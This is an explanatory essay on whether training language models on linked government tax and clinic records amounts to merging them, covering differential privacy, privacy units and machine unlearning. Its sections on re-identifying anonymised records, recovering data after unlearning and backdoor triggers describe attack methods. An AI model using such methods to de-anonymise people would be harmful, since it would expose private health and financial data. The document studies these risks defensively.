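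A model trained on joined histories, like life2vec, can learn this pattern directly. The two-hop experiments suggest that a model trained on the two files separately would have trouble learning it. Such a model might still learn a weaker pattern from details that appear in both files. For instance, if one district has many bakers and many epilepsy patients, the model could associate the job with the condition.

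The ministry could learn the pattern by joining only the records of volunteers, then apply that pattern to Ana, who had refused to have hers joined.

### How well do registers predict a life?

Real patterns may be much less informative than the invented one. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data from 2020 and earlier. One part used linked national registers of almost 6 million people, covering taxes, work, education, benefits, housing and families. The other used a detailed survey, with known outcomes for 1,382 people.

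The organisers scored the models with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of predicted parents who did have a child, and recall $R$, the share of actual parents the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best register model, which used decision trees, had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 score of 0.59. A version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model each scored 0.57. Predicting a birth for everyone would have scored about 0.26, because about 15% of people in the registers had a child. A simple model using age, sex, education, partnership and existing children scored only 0.19, so it is a rather weak baseline.

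The best survey model scored 0.76. That isn't directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey, but when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the survey model was still more accurate. Much of its advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have children. A model that used only those intentions scored 0.64 on the survey. Government records may cover someone's income, address and siblings for 25 years and still omit information that the person would give if asked.

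Training on more people wouldn't have helped much, since the register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 training examples. Joining the two sources helped somewhat. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available. The survey's test set had only 395 people, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

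Chance accounts for some of the remaining error. Sivak and colleagues simulated the luck involved in conception, pregnancy and contraception, and estimated that even perfect knowledge of people's intentions, ages and relationships would give a register score between 0.88 and 0.96.

These results make it doubtful that joining tax and benefit files lets a government foresee people's lives in detail. They are weaker evidence about Ana's epilepsy, because she already has it rather than being likely or unlikely to develop it. The registers in the competition also left out medical treatment and prescriptions. A prescription for an epilepsy drug would be a very good clue to epilepsy, even if a gap in pay is a poor one.

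### Recognising a record without a name

An official may also have a detailed record with no name on it and want to know whose it is. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem with chest X-rays in *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*. They assumed that an attacker had a hospital's anonymous images and, separately, the written reports. To match them, the attacker used publicly available models that score how well a text fits an image. The attacker could narrow the candidates by sex, five-year age band and X-ray beam direction, and keep only the matches that scored furthest above the second choice.

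*The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on texts in which software had replaced people's names. In one test, an attacker tried to work out who an email or medical letter was about from the words around the replaced name. In another, a language model was given a passage from a court judgment and chose the right person from ten candidates.

| Task | Correct | Expected from guessing |
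|---|---|---|
| Match an X-ray to one of 24,587 reports | 0.40% | 0.004% |
| Same, narrowed by sex, age and beam direction; 100 clearest matches | 67.7% | 3.6% |
| Same, narrowed by year as well | 99% | 19.9% |
| Identify a person in email, among 3,697 | 3.9% | 0.03% |
| Identify a patient in medical letters, among 207 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Choose from ten names, with invented names in the judgment | 11% | 10% |
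| Choose from ten names, with "[PERSON]" in the judgment | 34% | 10% |

The 67.7% covers only 100 of more than 25,000 images, so the attacker identifies very few, but he knows which matches to trust. The details about sex, age and beam direction alone reached at most 25.0% on 100 chosen images, and the model alone reached 2.0%. With a fuller collection of 123,100 reports, the combined figure fell to 37.2%. The attacker must also already have the reports, and the size of the lead did not show him when the right one was missing.

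In the email test, replacing names cut the share of people the attacker identified from 72% to 3.9%, which is still 146 times the rate expected from guessing. The result for medical letters is weaker evidence about replacing names, because the attack succeeded only 2.7% of the time even on unaltered letters. Many patients had only one letter, and doctors used much the same words about everyone.

In the last test, the invented names and the "[PERSON]" labels replaced the same words, yet the language model did much better with the labels. Maier and colleagues think it had probably seen the public judgments in training and could recall who was involved unless a false name misled it. On medical letters that were not public, it did no better than chance with either kind of replacement. If this explanation is right, a model trained on a clinic's original files might recognise patients in a copy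 with the names removed, and this would be memorisation even though it would look like inference from outside.

Linking software can also produce many convincing but wrong matches. In a simulation in *CVPL* (Khvatov and Neyman, 2026), a traditional method linked 93% of records, but only 13% of its links were correct. *CVPL* argues that a plausible link is a privacy risk even when it leads to the wrong person. For example, an official could attribute another patient's illness to Ana.

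### Is inference a kind of merging?

One view is that inference counts as merging if it gives officials the same kind of knowledge a merger would. The law may forbid the clinic to tell the tax office who has epilepsy, but an inspector who sees a gap in Ana's pay and consults the model can still come to suspect that she has it. The HEW committee had a similar worry when it described clinic staff reinterpreting a scratched wrist in light of an older record. Jayaraman and Evans point out that the source of a harmful inference makes no difference to the person harmed. They add that if the pattern comes from other people's data, a person has "no hope of preventing the inference by withholding their data".

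The opposing view is that merging requires access to Ana's own records. If the model would have given the same 15% had she never visited the clinic, it has not disclosed anything from her file. Jayaraman and Evans cite the argument that learning such patterns is simply science. Knowing that smokers often develop lung disease does not give doctors access to each smoker's medical records, and a rule against all such inferences would forbid most medical research.

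The second view describes what happened to Ana's records more accurately. But to find the pattern in the pay example, someone had to join the tax and clinic records of enough other people. The ministry may have merged thousands of people's records without merging hers, and those people could object even if she had no grounds to.

The model might also have combined memorisation with inference, by memorising the gap in Ana's pay and applying the general pattern to it when the official typed only her name. It would then be guessing at her health from her tax record, without using her clinic record. To check, the ministry could train one model without her tax record and another without her clinic record. If removing the tax record lowers the answer from 15% to 0.7% and removing the clinic record doesn't change it, the original model used her tax record and a pattern learned from both systems.

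The distinction also affects what Ana can do about a wrong answer. If the model has memorised a mistaken diagnosis, someone can correct the entry in the clinic's files and retrain the model. If it has wrongly inferred epilepsy from her pay, both of her records may already be accurate, so there may be nothing to correct.

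## Would differential privacy keep the systems separate?

Comparing a model trained with Ana's records to one trained without them can reveal how much her data affects the model, but only after both have been trained. Differential privacy, a mathematical condition on the training procedure, limits that effect in advance. If a ministry trains under a tight enough limit, nobody can learn much about Ana's own records from the model, whatever they ask it. Her protection depends largely on what the ministry counts as one unit of data.

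### The definition

Training involves chance, so the same records can produce slightly different models. Let $M$ be a training procedure, $D$ a dataset, and $D'$ the same dataset with one unit of data added or removed. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

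Here $S$ can be any result that might harm Ana, such as a model that answers "epilepsy" when an official asks about her. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much her data can raise the probability of that result. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, her data can make the result at most $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as likely. If $\varepsilon$ is 2, the limit is about 7.4 times.

The number $\delta$ (delta) is an extra allowance that has to be very small. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, Near and Darais (2023) point out that a procedure could publish one randomly chosen person's data in full and still meet the definition, as long as $\delta$ was greater than one divided by the number of people. In a country of 340 million, $\delta$ would have to be below about 3 in a billion to rule that out. The usual training method doesn't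 fail in this way.

### Training with noise

The usual method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Each step of ordinary training takes a batch of examples and shifts the weights against the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which the penalty rises fastest. The private version, which Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) set out in *It's My Data Too*, adds some work to each step:

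1. The program draws a random batch of about $B$ examples and computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of them.
2. It clips the gradients, which means shortening any that are longer than a fixed length $C$.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and divides by $B$.
4. It moves the weights using this noisy average.

In symbols, the second and third steps are

$$\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) \qquad\qquad \tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i + \sigma C z\right)$$

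where $z$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise.

If Ana has a rare diagnosis that the model predicts badly, her record may produce a long gradient. Clipping limits the gradient's length, so her record can't move the weights further than anyone else's can. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether a change in the weights came from her record or from chance. General patterns survive because thousands of examples move the weights in the same direction, while the noise has no consistent direction.

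Every step uses the data again, so the trainer also has to track the total privacy loss, which is called accounting. The simplest method is to add up the values of $\varepsilon$, so ten analyses at 0.1 each come to 1. Over many thousands of training steps, that sum would be too large to be useful. Accounting software calculates a much lower but still valid limit by using the exact shape of the noise and the fact that a random batch usually leaves out any given record. In practice, the trainer chooses $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the number of steps, and the software calculates how large $\sigma$ has to be.

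*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that computing a separate gradient for every example takes considerably more memory and time than ordinary training. But the resulting privacy guarantee covers the model's weights, so it holds even against someone who has copied the whole model. The paper considers this protection a poor match for a model that people can only query. A ministry that plans to give its model to several offices could have good reason to want it.

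### Six records, one person

The definition doesn't specify what counts as a unit of data. It might be one record, one stretch of text or everything about one person, and the same $\varepsilon$ means something very different in each case. Near and Darais think the unit is in many ways more important to real privacy than $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the ministry treats each record as a unit, with $\varepsilon = 2$ and, to keep the arithmetic simple, $\delta = 0$. Ana has six records: four quarterly pay reports in the tax system and two clinic visits. An observer starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that a particular one of these records was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 99. Examining the model can multiply those odds by at most $e^2$:

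$$\frac{1}{99} \times e^{2} \approx \frac{7.4}{99} \qquad \text{or a probability of about } 7\%$$

But the observer may care about Ana and not about a single record. He wants to know whether the training data contained all six of her records or none of them. To get from one dataset to the other, we have to remove six records, and each removal can change the probability of a result by a factor of $e^2$. The bound for all her data is therefore $\varepsilon = 6 \times 2 = 12$:

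$$\frac{1}{99} \times e^{12} \approx \frac{163{,}000}{99} \qquad \text{or a probability of over } 99.9\%$$

These percentages are upper limits, not results from actual attacks. The guarantee has to hold for the worst possible records and for an observer who knows everything else in the dataset. A real observer's estimate might stay close to 1% in both cases, but with a bound of 12, the ministry can't promise Ana that it will.

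The allowance $\delta$ grows even faster. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the simplest rule for a group of $k$ records gives $k\varepsilon$ and

$$\delta_k = \delta \times \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

For Ana's six records at $\varepsilon = 2$, $\delta$ becomes about 25,500 times larger. A $\delta$ of one in ten billion would grow to about 2.5 in a million, which is still tiny, but the often-quoted value of one in 100,000 would grow to about 0.25. Chua and colleagues point out that a more careful calculation gives tighter group bounds for DP-SGD, so these figures overstate the loss. Even so, protecting more records at once always weakens the guarantee.

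Near and Darais give the example of taxi records. If the unit of privacy is one trip, nobody can learn much about whether a particular trip took place, but they may still work out where the passenger lives, because so many trips end there. Limits per month have the same weakness, because they don't protect what recurs every month, such as a salary from Norte Bakery.

### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights, using differential privacy from the start. When it was released in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained this way, according to *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). The privacy guarantee, with $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens.

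Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The noise setting $\sigma$ was about 0.61, so the noise along any one direction was typically smaller than the largest contribution a single sequence could make. That much noise would hide a sequence rather poorly from an observer who knew which batch contained it. Much of the protection comes from the random sampling, which leaves the observer unsure whether any given batch contained the sequence.

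Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorisation by running the usual 50-token continuation test on about a million samples of its training data. They found no exact copies and no near-copies, in which up to 10% of the text differed. Every earlier Gemma model was trained without differential privacy and had detectable memorisation. This is good evidence that VaultGemma doesn't recite long passages but, as with other tests of this length, weaker evidence about short facts such as an income.

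The guarantee is weaker for repeated facts. In an announcement also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never saw it, but if many sequences contain the fact, the model will generally be able to supply it. Even exact copies of a sequence count separately. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and by the simple group rule a sequence that occurred seven times would have a bound of 14.

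This unit would suit government records poorly. If a record takes 50 tokens, one sequence would hold about 20 records, mostly about different people, and Ana's six records would probably end up in six different sequences. Sinha and McKenna write that protecting all of a person's data together would be a better choice where "there is a clear mapping between data and users".

Differential privacy also made VaultGemma less accurate. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, a similar-sized model trained without it, and 6.0% for the much older GPT-2. Google estimates that models trained with differential privacy are about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

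No larger successor to VaultGemma seems to be public. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has used the software internally to fine-tune models with several billion weights on thousands of machines. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha still used VaultGemma as the example of private training at production scale.

### What private training does to facts

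Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that a privately trained model makes more false statements rather than saying less about things it couldn't learn. They had models write encyclopedia articles, then used another model to split each article into claims and check them against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, 39.5% of the claims made by VaultGemma, the privately trained model, were right, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles were written after its training ended.

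In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. They made 15 passes through the data and repeated each fact between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, the model learned even facts that occurred once per pass. With $\varepsilon$ at 30, it learned only facts that occurred 60 times per pass. With $\varepsilon$ at 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those it had processed 900 times in all.

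That looks like much stronger protection than the guarantee provides, but it may not hold for a ministry. The experiment used only a few dozen facts, and noise does the most damage when a dataset is small. VaultGemma had a stricter $\varepsilon$ and still learned some general knowledge, because common facts recurred across its trillions of training tokens. A fact about Ana that recurs in a national file would fall between these two cases, but the results don't show where.

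False statements can harm Ana. Ramesh and colleagues found that noise spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, some of them wrong. If someone asks about her health, such a model may name an illness she has never had.

### Protecting everything about one person

Chua and colleagues tested two ways to fine-tune a model so that differential privacy protects each person rather than each record. The first caps each person's records at $k$, then adds enough noise to protect any $k$ records together. The second changes the training algorithm so that each step draws a random batch of people, averages the gradient over a few of each person's records, and clips that average. Someone with 5,000 records then has no more influence on a step than someone with two.

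Chua and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2 and 240,000 emails from Enron, and treated each sender as the unit to be protected. The median sender had written 2 emails and the most prolific had written 5,049, so a guarantee for single emails would have protected these people very unequally. They measured how much the protection worsened the model's predictions using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

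Without differential privacy, the perplexity was 19.5. With person-level privacy, it rose to about 28.5 at $\varepsilon = 8$ and to about 34 at $\varepsilon = 1$. On a second dataset of book summaries, where the unit of privacy was a book, it rose only from 25.6 to 27.3 at $\varepsilon = 1$. The increase therefore depends heavily on the data, and these results for a small model from 2019 are a poor guide to how much a large model's perplexity would rise.

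A national government has an advantage here because it has records on a great many people. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) calls person-level differential privacy the strongest protection against someone trying to work out whether a person's data was used, but warns that it can badly hurt a model's performance when the dataset covers few people. Studies commonly use datasets covering around 100,000 people, while the Enron data contained about 18,000 senders. A tax office with millions of taxpayers can spread the same noise over much larger batches than a ministry fine-tuning a model for one small region.

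### The matching paradox

Chua and colleagues could group the emails by sender because each email came with a sender's address. To guarantee that the model reveals little about Ana's combined records, the ministry would have to group them too, so that it could cap them together or average their gradients. It can't do that without knowing that taxpayer 40718 and patient C-226 are the same woman. Finding that out means matching records across the two systems, which the ministry was supposed to avoid.

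The ministry could ask an outside body to match the records, pass on only a list of which ones to use, and destroy the matching table afterwards. That would keep the table from the ministry's staff, but the outside body would still have matched the two systems.

Even within one system, records can be hard to assign to people, because a record may concern more than one person. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of an email wishing Bob a good recovery from surgery. If the software assigns it only to its sender, Alice, a guarantee for "all of Bob's data" doesn't cover it. They assign each email to its sender and all its recipients, then choose a set of emails in which nobody appears more than $k$ times. The largest such set is very hard to compute, so they use a quicker approximate method, which tends to favour emails that involve few people. The same method applied to tax files might keep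 Ana's own return and drop a payroll report that covers her and 40 colleagues.

Ganesh and colleagues' guarantee protects the contents of the records but treats the list of who appears in which record as already known. They think it unlikely that anyone could exploit this in practice. But if one of the systems is the addiction register, that list is sensitive, and the ministry would need to keep it secret by other means.

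The effect of an error in the map depends on its type. If the ministry mistakes two women called Ana Ruiz for one person, they share one allowance. Each still gets at least the protection the ministry promised, but the model learns less from their records. If the ministry fails to notice that two records belong to the same woman, it counts her as two people, and the bound on her privacy loss doubles.

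That second error suggests a way around the paradox. The ministry can deliberately treat Ana as two people, one in each system. The tax office groups its records by taxpayer number and the clinic groups its own by patient number, so neither needs the other's key. If each of these "people" has a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$, the group rule gives the real Ana an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2. The ministry could also cap the number of records each system contributes per person. If the tax office contributes at most four per taxpayer and the clinic at most two per patient, nobody has more than six in total, and the ministry can add enough noise to protect any six records.

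The table compares the choices for Ana's six records, again with $\varepsilon = 2$ for each unit and $\delta = 0$.

| Unit of privacy | Bound for all of Ana's data | Highest belief for an observer who starts at 1% | Does the ministry have to match the two systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record | 12 | Over 99.9% | No |
| One text sequence, if no record is split | 2 to 12, depending on how many sequences her records fall into | 7% to over 99.9% | No |
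| One person's records within each system | 4 | 36% | No |
| One person's records in both systems | 2 | 7% | Yes |

To avoid the match, the ministry has to add more noise. With two systems, it has to halve $\varepsilon$ within each one to give Ana the same overall bound, and with ten it has to divide $\varepsilon$ by ten. Chua and colleagues tested their methods on single datasets, so we can't tell from their results how much accuracy a model trained on several agencies' records would lose.

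The method also assumes that each agency's keys reliably link records to people. Anyone with two taxpayer numbers and one patient number would count as three people. A note in the clinic file of Ana's sister may mention Ana without giving Ana's patient number. Near and Darais warn that in free text it can be difficult or impossible to define a unit of privacy, because it is often unclear whose data is whose. When nobody can reliably assign records to people, Ganesh and colleagues suggest assuming a maximum number of records per person or assigning each record to just one person. Assuming a maximum is easy, but people with more records than that don't get the promised protection.

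### Why such a model can't be a lookup service

Suppose the ministry achieves a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ for everything about Ana in both systems, with a negligible $\delta$. A model trained without her data would give her true income one time in 128. Training on her data can raise that to at most

$$\frac{e^{1}}{128} \approx 2.1\%$$

An official who asked for her income would therefore almost always get a wrong answer or none. Repeating the question wouldn't weaken the guarantee, because the noise was added during training and the bound covers anything he could do with the finished model. For example, the result $S$ can be that his test picks out the right income after a thousand questions. Her data can make that result at most 2.7 times as likely as it would have been without her data.

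The same limit applies to joining and listing. If the official asks the model to list Norte Bakery's employees who have epilepsy, training on Ana's records can make her at most 2.7 times as likely to appear on the list. Differential privacy also weakens membership inference. At a false positive rate of 1%, no test could detect more than about 2.7% of the people in the training data, whereas the test by Ilić and colleagues detected 99% of the texts used to fine-tune an unprotected model.

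So a model with a tight person-level guarantee can't be used to look up individuals reliably, and in that respect it isn't a linked database. It is also useless for any job that depends on recalling Ana's file. If the ministry wants an assistant that can discuss her case, it has to let the model retrieve her record from a database, where the clinic's permissions still apply. The trained model could still supply general knowledge, such as how tax forms work or how patients usually describe their symptoms.

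All this depends on $\varepsilon$ being small. At $\varepsilon = 8$, where Chua and colleagues got their better results on email, the factor $e^8$ is nearly 3,000. Multiplying 1 in 128 by 3,000 gives about 23, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so the guarantee no longer limits it. The noise may well still keep Ana's income out of the model, as it kept out the invented facts in Ramesh's experiment, but the ministry would be relying on tests rather than a proof.

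### What the guarantee doesn't cover

Near and Darais state that differential privacy does not limit inferences the model could make even if it were trained without Ana's data, such as guessing at her health from a gap in her pay. The model can still learn a pattern that emerges only from joining many people's tax and clinic records, despite the noise added during training.

Differential privacy also doesn't protect the records before training. DP-SGD has to compute a gradient from every real record it uses, so whoever runs it needs access to the tax and clinic files. An administrator could copy both files and link them by name in an ordinary database while the private training was still running. Near and Darais write that a breach of the raw data would "completely nullify" the guarantee. If transferring the files was unlawful, adding noise later doesn't change that.

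A guarantee for one stage of training doesn't cover earlier stages either. Sinha and colleagues warn that when a developer uses differential privacy only for fine-tuning, the model may already have memorised personal details from its original training data. A ministry might train a model on tax records without differential privacy, then fine-tune it on the clinic's records with differential privacy. The noise added during fine-tuning would not remove any incomes the model had already memorised.

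### Judging a ministry's claim

NIST published the final version of its guidelines under the same title in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST says the changes from the draft made the language more precise, and that the guidelines are meant to help organisations assess claims such as a software vendor's promise that nobody can be re-identified.

Suppose a ministry announced only that it had trained its model "with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 2$". The draft's method would be to write down two situations that an official might want to tell apart, such as Ana visiting the clinic twice last year and Ana never going. The stated $\varepsilon$ applies to this pair if the unit is everything about one person, but not if the unit is a single visit, because the situations then differ by two units. The draft recommends starting with the person as the unit and relaxing that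 only after checking such cases.

It treats $\varepsilon \le 1$ as strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values up to 20, and experiments have found that the higher ones don't always provide meaningful privacy. Guarantees with different units or different values of $\delta$ aren't directly comparable. A reviewer would also need to examine the code, since small mistakes can break the guarantee without visible signs. They would also need to find out who can open the original files and what else the ministry has released from them.

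*On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) warns that someone may use a differential privacy guarantee to justify deploying a model without further review. This would be more tempting if a law treated such a guarantee as a safe harbour. A ministry could then comply by reporting a low $\varepsilon$ per record, while leaving the weakest protection to the people with the most records, often those who depend most on public services.

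## Can one agency's records be removed or walled off?

A ministry has to plan for differential privacy before it trains the model. Suppose this one didn't, and a court rules that the clinic should never have handed over its files and orders the ministry to remove the clinic's data from the model.

If the ministry had built a linked database, an administrator could delete the clinic's table with one command. The tax records would stay intact, and an auditor could confirm that the table was gone. The administrator can delete the clinic's training files just as easily, but that doesn't change the model's weights, and nobody can pick out which weights hold the clinic's data.

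Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that people use the word for two aims. Removal eliminates the data's influence on the weights, while suppression only makes the model less likely to produce certain answers. The court has ordered removal, but most unlearning methods for generative AI attempt suppression.

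### Retraining without the clinic's data

The surest way to comply is to train a new model on the tax records alone. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, call a deletion exact if it produces the same model as retraining. Since training involves chance, this usually means that every possible model must be as likely after the deletion as after retraining. If the ministry started from a public model and kept a copy, it only has to repeat the fine-tuning. The ministry may be able to afford this once, to remove a whole agency's records, but not every time a patient asks it to delete her record.

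Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) in *Machine Unlearning* to reduce the computing needed to fulfill removal requests. Suppose training on all the records takes 1,000 hours of computing.

1. The ministry divides the records among 20 shards and trains a separate model on each, which takes 50 hours per shard.
2. It divides each shard into ten slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice. Suppose each slice takes five hours.
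3. To answer a question, it runs all 20 models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

If all of Ana's records are in the eighth slice of one shard, the ministry goes back to the copy it saved before that slice and retrains on the last three slices without her records. This takes 15 hours instead of 1,000.

Bourtoule and colleagues measured smaller speedups when they handled several deletion requests together. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, processing eight deletions from a dataset of purchases was 4.63 times as fast as retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image recognition task, processing 39 deletions was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced that loss to about two points.

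Sharding stops helping once there are about three times as many requests as shards. With 60 random requests and 20 shards, the chance that a given shard is unaffected is $(19/20)^{60}$, or about 5%, so the ministry would have to retrain nearly every model.

The order to remove the clinic's records is an extreme case of this. If the ministry spread both agencies' records across the shards at random, every shard contains clinic records, and SISA doesn't reduce the retraining. If it gave the clinic its own shards, it can delete the models trained on those shards and keep the others without retraining. It would have had to separate the agencies' records before training began.

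SISA is also impractical for large language models, according to *DP2Unlearning* (2025), because the operator has to store many models and run all of them for every answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a much more efficient exact method, but it works only for simple models that fit a formula to features chosen in advance. The formula depends on the data only through sums, so deleting a record mostly means subtracting its share from those sums. The result matched retraining, apart from rounding, in all 2,400 requests they tested. When the model had to sort images into ten categories, it got only 49% right with hand-designed features. It got 98% right with features from a public model, but then the guarantee doesn't cover the data used to train that public model. A ministry could use this method for a narrow task such as deciding which tax returns to check, but not for a model that answers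 questions in sentences.

### Approximate unlearning

The cheaper approach is to adjust the weights of the existing model. One common method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the data to be forgotten. In a version that also protects the tax records, the program looks for weights $w$ that minimise

$$-\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{clinic}} L_w(x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{tax}} L_w(x)$$

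Here $L_w(x)$ is the usual training penalty on record $x$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training preserves the model's knowledge of tax. The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting clinic records. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports experiments in which gradient ascent took about 8 minutes for each item the model was trained to forget, and another common method took about 15.

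Researchers then test the model on the data it should have forgotten, the data it should have kept and some separate data. They may also use membership inference, as *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) does. Since any model guesses some diagnoses correctly, the target score on the forgotten data is that of a model retrained without that data, not zero.

Even a perfect result on these tests wouldn't prove that the data was gone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show mathematically that for any model, someone can build another with the same outputs whose hidden layers still contain everything an earlier model's hidden layers had learned. The old information has no active connection to the output.

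They also produced the problem in an image classifier. They trained it on some poisoned images so that it gave a preselected wrong answer when a picture contained a hidden trigger. Editing one layer cut the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but one to ten further training steps brought it back. They recommend comparing the model's internal layers with those of several models retrained without the data. This comparison is useful for research, but a ministry that can afford to retrain several models can comply with the court's order by using one of them.

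Language models have the same weakness. In one demanding test, researchers make a model forget a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and check whether the others come back. If the facts can't be worked out from one another, any that return must have stayed in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% for leading methods, and notes that even training on an unrelated task can undo the forgetting. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood further training. Applying the unlearning step again restored part of the effect, so an owner who controls every copy of the model can repeat it after each update.

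Compression can also bring the data back. To make a model cheaper to run, operators often round each weight to one of a few values. If the permitted values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, both round to 0.5 and the change is lost. *QUAIL* (2026) finds that with 4-bit compression, which allows 16 values, more than 99.9% of weights round to the same value before and after standard unlearning methods are applied. In some settings, over 80% of the forgotten knowledge returned.

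Newer methods are better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method on news articles and found that 4-bit compression raised the model's score for word-for-word recall from 1.1 to 5.8 out of 100, and its score for knowledge of their contents from 19.4 to 28.8. On books, neither score rose. The best method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) left a model able to answer only 3% of the forgotten questions after further training. In a harder test on whole topics, the figure reached 15% after 1,000 training steps.

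These results are good enough that a casual query is unlikely to recover a forgotten fact. But they come from small sets of facts, articles and books, and a clinic's system may hold millions of records in nearly identical wording. A court that wanted proof of removal would still have to ask for the model to be retrained without the records.

### What removal leaves behind

Even if the ministry retrains on the tax records alone, the new model may still be able to infer something about Ana's health from other people's data. Bogen and colleagues warn that removing data doesn't guarantee what a model will produce. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something close to Mickey Mouse because the training data included people's own photographs of the character. Similarly, a tax file might contain an employer's note about sick pay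 after Ana's seizure.

Whether this matters depends on why the court ordered the deletion. Bogen and colleagues suggest that if the complaint was that nobody consented to the use of the data, removing it may be enough, even if the model can still make inferences. If the aim was to keep Ana's illness from her employer, the ministry would also need to block answers that reveal it. A filter that recognises her diagnosis has to contain it, or something close to it, so the ministry might have to keep the information the court told it to delete.

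The ministry also has to find all the clinic's data. In the hidden-trigger experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified only 10% of the poisoned images. After retraining without those images, the trigger still worked 76–100% of the time because the other poisoned images were still in the training data. Retraining would likewise not remove any clinic records the ministry had missed, and some may have been copied into other systems.

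Surviving copies of the original model also create a risk, because anyone who has both the old and the new model can compare them for clues to what the ministry deleted. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (2025) uses both models to extract text that retraining had removed. This doubled the success rate in some tests and also worked on simulated medical records. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their simple models before and after an exact deletion, they could pick out the deleted records with an AUC of 0.89–0.98. People who asked the ministry to delete their records might therefore be easier to identify than if they had not asked. To prevent this, the ministry would have to destroy every copy of the old weights.

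Even an agency that wants to find all the copies may be unable to. In March 2025 a US judge temporarily blocked the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) from Social Security systems and ordered it to delete any personal data it held (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 the Justice Department acknowledged in a court filing that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an unapproved outside server (Luhby and Sneed, 2026). According to FedScoop, Social Security officials hadn't known about it. They could not tell what the staff had shared or whether it was still on the server. That case concerned ordinary data, but model weights are also files that someone can copy.

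The ministry may also have used the first model's answers to train a second one. If those answers included diagnoses, the second model may have learned them without processing a clinic record, and retraining the first model won't remove them from the second. Retraining also won't undo what officials have already done. If the benefits office stopped Ana's payments because of a model's answer, someone has to find that decision and review it.

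### Correcting one wrong entry

Suppose the clinic discovers that Ana only fainted and doesn't have epilepsy. A clerk can correct the database by changing one cell, but Bogen and colleagues suggest that correcting a model could mean replacing the wrong entry in the training data and retraining. The ministry could save money by collecting corrections and retraining once a year, but Ana's diagnosis might then stay wrong in the model for months.

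Fine-tuning the model on the corrected sentence is much quicker, but it may not correct the model's answers to related questions. In the citizenship experiments described earlier, models that had learned a person's new country often still got its head of state wrong. A model that had learned Ana's new diagnosis might still say that she shouldn't drive. It might also keep naming her when someone asks which bakery workers have epilepsy, since learning a fact in one direction often doesn't change the answer to the reverse question.

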